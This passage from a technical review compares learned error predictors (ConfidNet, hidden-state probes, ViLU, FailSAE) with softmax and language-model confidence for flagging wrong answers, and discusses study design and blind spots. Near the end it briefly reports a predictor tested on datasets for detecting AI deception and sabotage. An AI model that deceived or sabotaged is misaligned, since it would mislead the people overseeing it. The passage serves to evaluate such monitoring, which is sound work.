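| Dataset | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet | Precision-recall area, softmax | Precision-recall area, ConfidNet | Same, trained on held-out images |
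|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.377 | 0.574 | 0.334 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.342 |
| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.507 | 0.480 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.454 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.720 | 0.737 | 0.739 |
| CamVid | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.485 | 0.505 | 0.502 |

ConfidNet won every comparison, but raised the AUROC by less than one percentage point each time. The precision-recall gains are much larger on MNIST because errors there are rare. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 10,000 digits wrong, and a score flags 80 of those errors and 1% of the correct answers. About 45% of the flagged digits are then errors. Halving the false alarms raises that share to 62% and saves work for anyone checking flagged digits by hand, although the AUROC hardly moves.

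Even with unlimited data, ConfidNet would not always rank inputs correctly, because its training target averages to $\sum_y \eta_y(x)\,q_y(x)$, which differs from the correctness probability. Suppose the bank's reader outputs the true posterior for two digits. The first is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. The second is a 7 with probability 0.6, and the other nine numerals share the remaining probability equally. A perfectly trained ConfidNet would give the first digit 0.50 and the second 0.38, although the reader is more likely to be right about the second. The target still helped in practice. When Corbière and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 to predict right or wrong directly instead, the area under the precision-recall curve dropped from 0.499 to 0.480. They think the graded target carries more information when there are few errors to learn from.

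### More datasets, smaller gains

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, including kidney cells, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The scores included ConfidNet and TrustScore, which measures whether an image's features lie closer to training images of the predicted class than to those of any other class. The study applied every score to the same classifier where possible. When a method needed its own classifier, the architecture and regularisation stayed the same.

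No score beat softmax consistently. TrustScore did well on some datasets and badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes less cleanly. But Bernhardt and colleagues left out ConfidNet's last training step, which fine-tunes a copy of the classifier's feature layers and had added one or two points of area under the precision-recall curve in 2019. Their smallest dataset has only about 156 test images, of which the classifier got about 40 wrong, too few to detect gains as small as ConfidNet's. The retinal set, with 42,670 test images, doesn't have that problem.

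Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested more kinds of failure, using corrupted images, new varieties of familiar classes and classes absent from training as well as ordinary test images. They measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage. The table gives this as wrong answers per 1,000 accepted, for a convolutional network on ordinary test images. The middle score, Monte Carlo dropout, averages the softmax over 50 passes, each with a different random set of units switched off.

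| Dataset | Softmax | Softmax averaged over dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animals in camera traps) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
| BREEDS (broad ImageNet categories) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 |

ConfidNet beat plain softmax on three datasets and lost on three. It halved the errors on CAMELYON and more than doubled them on iWildCam. Results on CAMELYON varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs. They describe the iWildCam result as a failure to generalise to more complex data, but this doesn't explain much, since ConfidNet almost matched softmax on BREEDS.

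Results on corrupted images were also inconclusive. ConfidNet had 88.8 errors per 1,000 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images against 93.0 for softmax, but 290 against 289 on CIFAR-100. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar images did best when the new images were nothing like the training data, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. Softmax scores usually beat them on milder shifts. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method outperformed a softmax baseline across the full range of failures.

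### How much the baseline gains from care

Rounding makes the softmax scores in many comparisons worse than they need to be. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which can't represent values very close to 1. If a network's top logit leads the others by more than about 17, its confidence is rounded to exactly 1, so all such inputs are tied and can't be ranked against each other.

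Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect of 32-bit rounding on the softmax confidence of a vision transformer that classified 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Rounding affected 82% of the inputs. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the confidence's AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.889 to 0.944 on BREEDS. The smaller convolutional networks were less confident, and 32-bit rounding made almost no difference to them, so rounding can't explain ConfidNet's gains in 2019. But a second model that beat a vision transformer's 32-bit confidence by nine points on CIFAR-10 might only be making up for the rounding error.

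Tuning the logits can also improve softmax confidence. Temperature scaling can change the ranking of inputs when there are more than two classes, although Corbière and colleagues and Bernhardt and colleagues both state that it cannot. Cattelan and Silva adjusted the logits and considerably improved the ranking for some ImageNet networks. ConfidNet's 2019 gain of 0.006 in AUROC on CIFAR-10 is small enough that a tuned softmax score might have matched it. In the later studies, softmax confidence was competitive with the learned predictors even without tuning.

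### Methods that also change the classifier

A comparison of two scores is hard to interpret if each comes with its own classifier. For example, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout average on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both in the original experiments and in those of Jaeger and colleagues. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the answers accepted with dropout contained fewer errors overall.

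The AUROC can rise when a classifier gets worse, because a method may make the network fail on some easy images in ways that are obvious from the score. The error rate averaged over coverage avoids this problem but combines accuracy with ranking, so it's unclear from a better value which of the two improved. The cleanest design keeps the classifier's answers the same and changes only the score.

*Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested three methods that train a network to classify and to abstain at the same time. SelectiveNet has a separate output for accepting or rejecting each input, while Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training add an extra class for abstention. Feng and colleagues trained each network as its designers intended, then ignored the abstention output and ranked the same answers by the softmax over the real labels. The error rates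 at 80% coverage on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, were as follows:

| Method | Its own abstention score | Softmax of the same network |
|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 6.00% | 4.47% |
| Deep Gamblers | 5.21% | 4.52% |
| Self-adaptive training | 5.20% | 4.46% |

Softmax also had the lower average error at every other coverage where the two selections could differ, except where SelectiveNet failed completely. During training, SelectiveNet gives less weight to the images it would reject. At a target coverage of 10%, it could give little weight to most of the training set, and its error rate on accepted images was 99%, no better than guessing among 100 classes. Joint training carries the risk that the predictor never learns the inputs the rejector excludes, and this is an extreme case.

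These methods became known for outperforming ordinary networks, and Feng and colleagues attribute that success to more accurate classification. An ordinary network classified 85.7% of ImageNet100 images correctly, compared with 86.2% to 86.5% for the three abstaining networks. The extra outputs seem to have acted as regularisation.

Their own improvement has the same confound. They added a term to the training loss that makes the network more confident, and selected by softmax. On StanfordCars at 70% coverage, these changes lowered the error rate of self-adaptive training from 21.3% to 15.8%. Only 0.6 points of the drop came from switching to softmax, and the other 4.9 came from the new loss. The new loss also lowered the error rate at full coverage, where no examples are rejected, from 37.7% to 32.5%.

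### Where the predictor's training errors come from

An error predictor needs examples of errors, and a well-fitted classifier makes few. The designer can collect them from the classifier's training set, where the network has memorised many of the labels, or from held-out data that could have been used to improve the classifier.

Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet both on the classifier's own training images and on a held-out tenth of the images. When they used the held-out tenth, its area under the precision-recall curve fell below that of softmax on both MNIST networks and on SVHN. A tenth of MNIST's training set is 6,000 digits, and networks that are right more than 97% of the time make fewer than 180 errors on it. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but on only 66.0% of held-out ones. Held-out images therefore supplied many errors of the kind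 the network makes on new data, and training ConfidNet on them worked slightly better than training it on the classifier's training images.

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, show how much a larger held-out set can hurt performance. They compared 18 methods on 20 image and 24 tabular datasets, at seven levels of coverage. Two of the methods, from Franc and colleagues, train the classifier on half of the training data and an error predictor on the other half. One of these uses least-squares regression, which would recover the classifier's expected loss exactly with unlimited data.

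On the datasets with more than two classes, that regression did worst. Pugnana and colleagues divided each method's error rate by that of always guessing the most common class. At 99% coverage, the ratio was 0.256 for the regression and 0.197 for an ordinary network with softmax confidence. Almost no inputs are rejected at that coverage, so most of the difference must come from the regression method's classifier, which was trained on half as much data. At 70% coverage, the softmax ratio had fallen to 0.127, while the regression's was still 0.256. On average, rejecting the inputs that the regression ranked riskiest removed no more errors than rejecting inputs at random.

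With two classes, the regression was again among the worst. Its ratio fell only from 0.544 to 0.529, while the ratio for softmax fell from 0.488 to 0.363. These averages combine images and tables, so they don't show whether error predictors do better on images or on tables. The tabular experiment of Gollakota and colleagues suggests that there is little for an error predictor to find once a classifier is well calibrated.

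An ensemble scored by its average softmax ranked first at every level of coverage, though at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it at each level. ConfidNet was significantly worse than the best methods at one or more levels. When Pugnana and colleagues tested the classifiers on images of random pixels, most methods trained on the kidney-cell dataset accepted nearly all of them, but the otherwise unsuccessful regression and an ensemble scored by entropy rejected every one.

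### Better probabilities in the same order

Some gains over softmax may involve no improvement in ranking. In a simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, two models that gave the same answers had calibration errors of 0.02 and 0.45, but both had an AUROC of 0.82 because they ranked the inputs in the same order.

In Rabanser and Papernot's experiment, a small network's advantage over softmax grew during training on CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars but hardly changed on CIFAR-10. They interpret the growth as a sign that the network learned information useful for ranking answers, and they recommend heads like ConfidNet to improve the ranking. But they measured squared error, which also falls when a predictor corrects overconfidence. On CIFAR-100 the advantage grew even against temperature-scaled confidence, so a single correction for the whole dataset was apparently not enough to match the small network.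 The experiment still does not show whether using the small network to select answers would have produced fewer errors at a given coverage.

The difference between the datasets probably has more to do with the classifier's fit than with the number of errors available. The held-out fifth of CIFAR-10 contains 10,000 images, so the 5.7% error rate of Jaeger and colleagues' convolutional network would produce about 570 errors. StanfordCars has only about 1,600 held-out images, but the 38% error rate that Feng and colleagues found for self-adaptive training would produce about 600. The room for improvement differs much more. Even if a network that misclassifies 5.7% of images assigned a confidence of 1 to every prediction, the best possible error predictor would have an advantage of at most 0.057. At a 38% error rate, the limit is 0.38.

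### Classifiers working on unfamiliar tasks

CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, can sort images into categories it never trained on, a task called zero-shot classification. It compares the image with a caption for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a dog", and turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. These probabilities are not fitted to the new task, so a second model trained on labelled examples of that task has a clear opportunity to predict CLIP's errors better than CLIP's own confidence does.

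Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *ViLU*. It takes CLIP's features for the image, for the label CLIP predicted, and for a mixture of all the candidate labels weighted by their relevance to the image. They trained it on each of 13 labelled datasets to predict whether CLIP's label was wrong. The AUROC rose from 0.899 to 0.983 on CIFAR-10, from 0.808 to 0.895 on ImageNet and from 0.866 to 0.987 on a set of flower photographs. These gains in ranking are more than ten times the size of ConfidNet's. Temperature scaling raised the average AUROC of CLIP's own confidence only from 0.818 to 0.820.

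Most of the improvement on ImageNet came from information about the labels. A version of ViLU using only the image features had an AUROC of 0.787, below that of CLIP's own confidence. Adding the features of the predicted label raised it to 0.888. For example, CLIP often mistakes container ships for ocean liners, so a predictor given the label "ocean liner" can learn to treat it as less reliable. Part of the gain may come from learning how reliable each label is, which a simple table of accuracy by predicted label could also capture. Such corrections don't always work, though. Rel-U, which learns which labels CLIP's probabilities tend to confuse, had an AUROC of only 0.751 on ImageNet.

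CLIP also made many errors, classifying only 63% of images correctly on average. ViLU needed only 2.5% of the ImageNet training data to outperform CLIP's confidence. With so many errors, training ViLU to classify CLIP's answers as right or wrong worked better than training it to predict the size of CLIP's loss, with an AUROC of 0.886 against 0.848 on ImageNet. Corbière and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where their classifier made few errors.

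But ViLU learns from labelled examples that CLIP never had. Those labels could also be used to train a new classifier on CLIP's features, which would correct some of the wrong answers and have its own softmax confidence. None of the baselines in the main comparison does this. The result shows that CLIP's zero-shot confidence is easy to beat with labelled data from the task, but it is weak evidence about classifiers already trained on the task.

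A transfer test supports this reading. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on 12 million captioned web images and applied it to 12 of the labelled datasets without further training. They measured the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, where lower is better. When they trained ViLU on each dataset's own labels, its rate averaged 40.7 points lower than that of CLIP's confidence. Without those labels, the gap shrank to 1.9 points, with ViLU at 68.6% and CLIP's confidence at 70.5%. They write that ViLU did better on all 12 datasets, but by their own figures it did worse on four, including StanfordCars, where its rate was 84.1% and that of CLIP's confidence was 73.4%.

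*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) predicts CLIP's failures using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses CLIP's internal features as a long list of mostly inactive ones, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The predictor uses the 300 most active of 49,152 features and reached an AUROC of 0.939 on CIFAR-10, 0.856 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on ImageNet, beating all four rival methods. A version that used CLIP's features directly did worse.

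The four methods compared with FailSAE don't include CLIP's plain softmax confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether FailSAE improves on it. The test set also mixes clean photographs with corrupted ones and ones altered by an attacker to cause errors. A predictor could score well on this set by recognising signs of tampering, even if it were no better than softmax at identifying the clean photographs CLIP misclassifies.

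## Learned error predictors against a language model's own probabilities

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its confidence is the softmax probability of the label it returns. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns probabilities only to the next token. Researchers have at least four ways to get a confidence for a whole answer, and an error predictor that beats one of them may lose to another.

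### Four measures of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch*. The model assigns probability 0.30 to "George Eliot", 0.25 to "Mary Ann Evans" (the novelist's real name), 0.25 to "It was George Eliot", 0.10 to "The novelist George Eliot" and 0.10 to "Jane Austen". Asked when the United States bought Alaska, it assigns 0.60 to "1867", 0.25 to "1868" and 0.15 to "1869". It returns the most probable wording each time, and both answers are right.

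| Measure | *Middlemarch* | Alaska | Which answer looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.30 | 0.60 | Alaska |
| Entropy of the first token | 1.5 | 0 | Alaska |
| Share of samples that agree | 0.90 | 0.60 | *Middlemarch* |
| Stated confidence (say) | 90% | 90% | Neither |

The token probability is low for *Middlemarch* because the model divides its probability among four correct wordings, as MT5 did with its sentence rewrites. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. If the model splits long numbers into pieces, the first token for Alaska has no entropy, because all three years begin with "186". Agreement among samples doesn't depend on wording, but it requires running the model several times and deciding which answers mean the same thing. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when asked how sure it is.

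An error predictor that ranked *Middlemarch* above Alaska would disagree with the first two measures and agree with the third. If that ranking is right, the predictor has outperformed the token probability but not what an engineer could get by sampling.

Agreement is the closest of the four to a classifier's reported posterior, because it adds up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer. But it is still the probability that the model will write the answer, which depends on the sampling settings. Halving the temperature would raise the agreement on "1867" from 0.60 to 0.81 without changing the model. Basic training also rewards a language model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. So when a second model beats the token probability at forecasting errors, the result may only show that this probability was never a good estimate of correctness. Multiple-choice questions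 are an exception, because the probabilities of the letters A to D can serve as a posterior much like a classifier's.

### Probes

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and, here, predicts whether the model's answer is right. Engineers train it on questions with known answers and leave the model unchanged. Like ConfidNet, it predicts errors from an internal representation. Running it takes very little compute, but it needs access to the hidden states, which users can't get from most leading commercial models.

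Many probes just compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give a formula for a family of such weights:

$$w_\lambda \;\propto\; (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

For a correctness probe, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states within each group. With a very large $\lambda$, the weights are the difference between the two averages. A smaller $\lambda$ gives less weight to directions in which the hidden state varies a lot within each group. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, setting $\lambda=0$ gives the Fisher discriminant. When both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score computed from that hidden state has a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant's. In practice, there are usually fewer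 examples than dimensions, so $\Sigma$ is not invertible and $\lambda$ has to be positive.

A probe has two advantages over a raw confidence score: access to the hidden state and training on labelled answers. To measure how much the hidden state contributes, an engineer can fit a baseline to the same labels using only the output signals and compare the probe with it.

### Giving the output signals the same labels

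In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to predict whether each of six models had answered trivia questions correctly, and compared them with one of the weaker baselines, the models' stated confidence. The best features came from converting the hidden state at every layer into next-token probabilities and measuring, for example, their entropy. With these features, the classifier was right about 78% of the time for Llama 2 13B. The model's stated confidence was right 61% of the time, hardly better than assuming that every answer was correct. For the newer Llama 3 8B, stated confidence did slightly better than the classifier, at 78.9% against 78.2%. Since the features included entropies from layers close to the model's output, the comparison doesn't show how much the classifier would improve on output entropy alone.

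*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares two probes on the model Qwen3.5-9B with four output signals, before and after Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability of being right. The table gives the average squared error.

| Signal | Raw | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.202 | 0.196 |
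| Agreement among samples | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| "Computed confidence" | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Entropy of the sampled answers | 0.663 | 0.189 |

After scaling, the linear probe's lead over the best output signal shrank from 0.024 to 0.003. Entropy improved most, presumably because it is not a probability and rises when the model is less sure. Its raw score was far below all the others, but it needed only a two-parameter correction. The linear probe also had the highest calibration error of the six after scaling, 0.072, while computed confidence had the lowest, 0.016.

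Platt scaling treats all tasks alike. For three commercial models, Shi and colleagues fitted a single curve to output signals from several datasets. This reduced the overall calibration error to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. This is grouping loss, and a second model that recognised the dataset could correct some of it without using hidden states.

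Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, also gave labels to their baseline, but their probe predicted drops in the model's confidence rather than correctness. They wrote physics problems in sets of four, varying only an irrelevant detail within each set, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. In that example, Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer every time, but its probability for this answer fell by a factor of almost three as the floor area grew. The probe had to predict which sets would make the probability fall by a factor of about 1.65 or more.

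The probe's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.727 for token entropy fitted to the same labels, 0.651 for a classifier using the words of the problem, and 0.480 for another language model acting as judge. The probe's lead of 0.033 over entropy has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, and the probe had the advantage that Mishra and colleagues reported the best of 28 layers. The probe had a slightly lower squared error, 0.204 against 0.214, but entropy missed fewer of the sensitive sets when both raised false alarms on 10% of the others. The 135 sets of problems are too few to show whether the probe has a small real advantage.

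Output signals may also transfer better than probes to new kinds of input. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, trained two probes on sums written in digits and applied them to sums written out in English, Spanish and Italian. For Llama-3.1-8B, they ran one regression that included the probes, two output measures (one of them entropy), and a measure of how strongly each problem engaged the model's usual arithmetic circuitry. Entropy explained the most variance in correctness in all three languages, from 11.1% in Italian to 20.4% in Spanish. The circuit measure came close only in English, and neither probe explained more than the circuit measure in any language. The probes might have done better with training examples in words, but an engineer who moves a probe to a new task often has no training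 examples for that task.

### Hard questions

A probe can also do well by detecting hard questions. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with 90% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A predictor that distinguished the two kinds without using the attempt would have an AUROC of 0.90.

Predicting errors from a question's difficulty is a good way to decide when to abstain. The program that recognised hurried handwriting for the bank did the same thing. But if difficulty explains a probe's success, a simple classifier that looks only at the question may do equally well. A probe that detects only difficulty also can't choose between two answers to the same question, or detect that one attempt is going wrong when another would have succeeded.

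Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two kinds of success. The AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and each such pair comes either from one question or from two. If $\pi$ is the share of pairs that come from one question, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\pi\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

A score that depends only on the question gives the same value to both answers in a within-question pair, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5. In a test with one attempt per question, $\pi$ is zero and the AUROC reflects only differences between questions.

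Published probes have predicted the outcome of a model's reasoning with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, in one case from the first four tokens. Bulut predicted the outcomes of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 with an AUROC of 0.873 without looking at any reasoning. The prediction used the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

Bulut then rebuilt the four-token probe on mathematics problems that a smaller model had attempted 256 times each. Its overall AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, no better than chance. A new probe, trained after removing each problem's average hidden state, did no better at four tokens and reached 0.556 at 32 tokens. Most of this small signal came from three of the 22 problems tested. These results cover only the first few hundred tokens,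 when an attempt may not yet have gone wrong, so they don't rule out a probe that detects errors later.

Other features of a question can have the same effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training. A probe can then predict errors by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The remedy is to add obscure older questions that the model also gets wrong, and to compare the probe with a classifier that uses the question's year, topic, length and keywords. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted success on 444 programming tasks better than chance, so the study removed its linear effect from the hidden states before training a second probe. In the physics experiment, a probe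 applied to 15 new sets of problems had an AUROC of 0.820 overall but only about 0.67 and 0.69 within the two types of problem.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested probes both across and within questions. The model, Ouro, is looped, meaning that it passes each token through the same layers four times. It answered logic questions with "True", "False" or "Unknown". The probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. However, prompt length and the number of proof steps together had an AUROC of 0.686.

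Kirin therefore generated 1,164 more questions and added six facts about each one to the baseline. The baseline then had an AUROC of 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline alone, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. One of the six facts was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question. This made the baseline stronger than one a user could build, so the gain over a realistic baseline may be somewhat larger.

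Kirin also paired right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, while the baseline did so in 52%. So the probe used information besides the question's difficulty, but that information was also in the text: a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of pairs. Both seem to have detected answers that were about to conclude too soon. The probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer was the first to state its conclusion, and 52% of the time otherwise. On school mathematics problems and on another version of Ouro, the within-question results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

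Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, made all their comparisons within programming problems. They mainly studied diffusion language models, which fill in a partly blank text over several rounds, whereas ordinary autoregressive models write from left to right. For each model, the probe's weights were the difference between the average hidden state of programs that passed their tests and the average for programs that failed.

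For the diffusion model DiffuCoder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and token entropy had 0.838. A second confidence measure, which hides the answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it, had 0.798. For the autoregressive Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe had 0.677 and the log-probability of the program had 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 95 programs for 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues chose the probe's layer using the same scores they reported, so its 0.004 lead over token entropy is not evidence that the probe is better. The probe did respond to correctness, not just style. When they made small changes to working programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", the probe still separated those that passed from those that failed, with an AUROC of about 0.67 to 0.69. But the model's own probabilities were just as good at ranking programs for the same problem, and they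 required no labels.

Comparing several models on one item also holds difficulty fixed. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, studied models that locate an object in a photograph by writing the coordinates of a box around it. The average probability of the coordinate tokens predicted errors poorly, with AUROCs of 0.612 to 0.665. This resembles the *Middlemarch* problem, since moving a box by a few pixels changes the tokens but usually not whether the box is right.

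Cui and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the model's box from the hidden state just before the model writes it. A large difference between the predicted and written boxes suggests an error, and fitting the map requires no correct answers. They added this signal to a probe and flagged the most suspicious fifth of the boxes for review. This caught 60.7% of the boxes around the wrong object, compared with 50.5% for the probe alone and 30.9% for token probability. The share of all errors caught barely changed, from 51.8% to 52.4%. The signal therefore helps mainly when a box around the wrong object is much worse than a loose box around the right one, for example when a robot will pick up whatever is in the box.

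They then took items on which one model was right and another had boxed the wrong object. In 60.8% of these cases, the difference between predicted and written boxes was larger for the model that had erred, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the signal therefore reflects how difficult the photographs and descriptions are, though some of it reflects the particular model's answer.

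### The gains that remain

Two earlier studies are often cited in favour of probes. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) found that probes detect errors much better when they use the hidden states at the answer tokens, but that probes trained on one dataset did not transfer well to others. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) compared right and wrong answers to the same factual question, so question difficulty can't explain its result. Scores from hidden states ranked the right answer first more often than scores from token probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. Both studies measured ranking, which no strictly increasing recalibration of a single output score can change. Fitting several output signals together can change the ranking, so it might have narrowed the gap.

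On long chains of reasoning, a hidden-state probe slightly outperformed a fitted baseline. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared the probe with boosted trees that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked. For two sizes of Qwen3, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81, while the text features reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 they had decided in advance to require. Combining the probe's score with the text features also worked better than the text features alone.

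That probe was least useful on the failures the larger model was least able to recover from. The researchers restarted the model from different points in its failed attempts to see whether it could still reach the right answer. When a single step had put the answer out of reach, the probe missed 81% of failures, meaning it gave them at least a 50% chance of being right. It missed a similar share on problems the model could hardly ever solve. When the model could have recovered until the end, the probe missed 47%.

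Hidden states typically add 0.03 to 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that has learned from labels and includes some description of the question or the reasoning. In the physics and logic experiments, the interval for that gain included zero. Results are mixed when comparing answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues found a substantial gain on facts, Miglani and colleagues found none on code, and the probe on Ouro did no better than a word count. A company that already runs its model several times per question has even less to gain. Kirin found that once several answers were finished, adding the early probe to their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about whether to abstain.

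Agreement among samples, however, can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. Shi and colleagues trained an error predictor by adding small adjustable components to Qwen3.5-9B and giving it the question, the model's reasoning and its answer. To prevent it from scoring well by recognising the dataset, they computed the AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results. The trained predictor reached 0.728 and agreement among five samples reached 0.698, a difference that could be due to chance. On two datasets about detecting deception and sabotage, the predictor averaged 0.730 and agreement 0.616, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. In the sabotage dataset, the model gave five identical answers to 62% of the items, so agreement gave all of those items the same score. The trained predictor could still rank them, and it needed only one answer per question instead of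 five.

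## Shared features and inherited blind spots

Agreement among samples misses the mistakes a model makes every time, and an error predictor that reads the model's hidden states has a similar limit. If two inputs produce the same features, the predictor has to give them the same score, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other.

### One estimate for every input with the same features

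Let $f(x)$ be the features that the error predictor reads, such as the last layer of the bank's reader. The predictor outputs a single number for all inputs that share a feature vector $v$. Its squared error is lowest when that number is the average error rate among those inputs:

$$e(v)=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\kappa(X)\mid f(X)=v\big].$$

More data or a larger network can bring the output closer to $e(v)$ but cannot change $e(v)$. Chow's bound therefore applies with $f(x)$ in place of $x$, so no rule that uses only the features has an expected loss below $\mathbb{E}[\min\{e(f(X)),c\}]$.

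Suppose a batch of the bank's digits all share one feature vector, and the reader labels them all "7". Ordinary sevens make up 90% of the batch, and the reader gets 1% of these wrong. The other 10% have the long upstroke of a continental 1, and the reader gets 70% of these wrong. The average error rate is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.70=0.079$, so every well-trained predictor on these features outputs 7.9% for both kinds. At $c=0.25$ the bank accepts the whole batch, with an average loss of 0.079 per digit. If a predictor could separate the two kinds, the bank would accept the ordinary sevens and send the rest to the clerk, with an average loss of $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.25=0.034$.

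As with the hurried handwriting, an imperfect separation can save money. In this case, it does so as long as more than about 35% of the flagged digits have the upstroke.

The model errs on digits with the upstroke, and its features don't distinguish them from digits it handles well. Such inputs are a blind spot, and an error predictor that uses only those features inherits it. The predictor's forecast of 7.9% is calibrated, but its AUROC within the batch is 0.5. A predictor that separated the two kinds of digit would reach about 0.93.

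### Where the distinction was lost

The argument applies only to distinctions that are missing from the features. A model may represent a distinction internally without using it in its answer, and a second model can then use it. The remedy therefore depends on whether the distinction is missing from the features or is present but unused.

| Where the distinction was lost | What can recover it |
|---|---|
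| At the output layer | A second head that reads the hidden features |
| In the features | A model that reads the raw input, or features from another source |
| Before the input | New information, such as the amount in words |
| Nowhere, but the predictor can't extract it | A larger predictor, more labels, or features that make the distinction easier to read |

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) found losses at two points in the same vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each question showed a marked point or shape in one image and asked which of four candidates in a second image matched it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the shapes were squiggles and the second image contained exact copies, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time. A probe on the hidden state from which the model produces its answer found the right candidate 64% of the time. Recalibrating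 the model's probabilities for the four options still left it 21 percentage points behind the probe, so the hidden state contained a comparison that the output did not use.

When the model had to match corresponding parts of different objects in photographs, it was right 44% of the time, and the same kind of probe did no better, at 43%. The information had not reached the answer position. Zhang could still recover some of it from the hidden states for the image, where a readout was about 16 percentage points more accurate than the probe. Some of that gain may come from giving the readout the locations of the points, which the model had to find itself. An error predictor attached only to the final hidden state would miss any information that remained in the image tokens.

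These probes predict the right option rather than the chance of error, but an engineer could flag an answer whenever the probe's choice differs from the model's. Engineers can also use the information to repair the model. Zhang raised accuracy on the photographs by 25 to 28 points by training only the attention heads that compare the two images, about 0.02% of the parameters.

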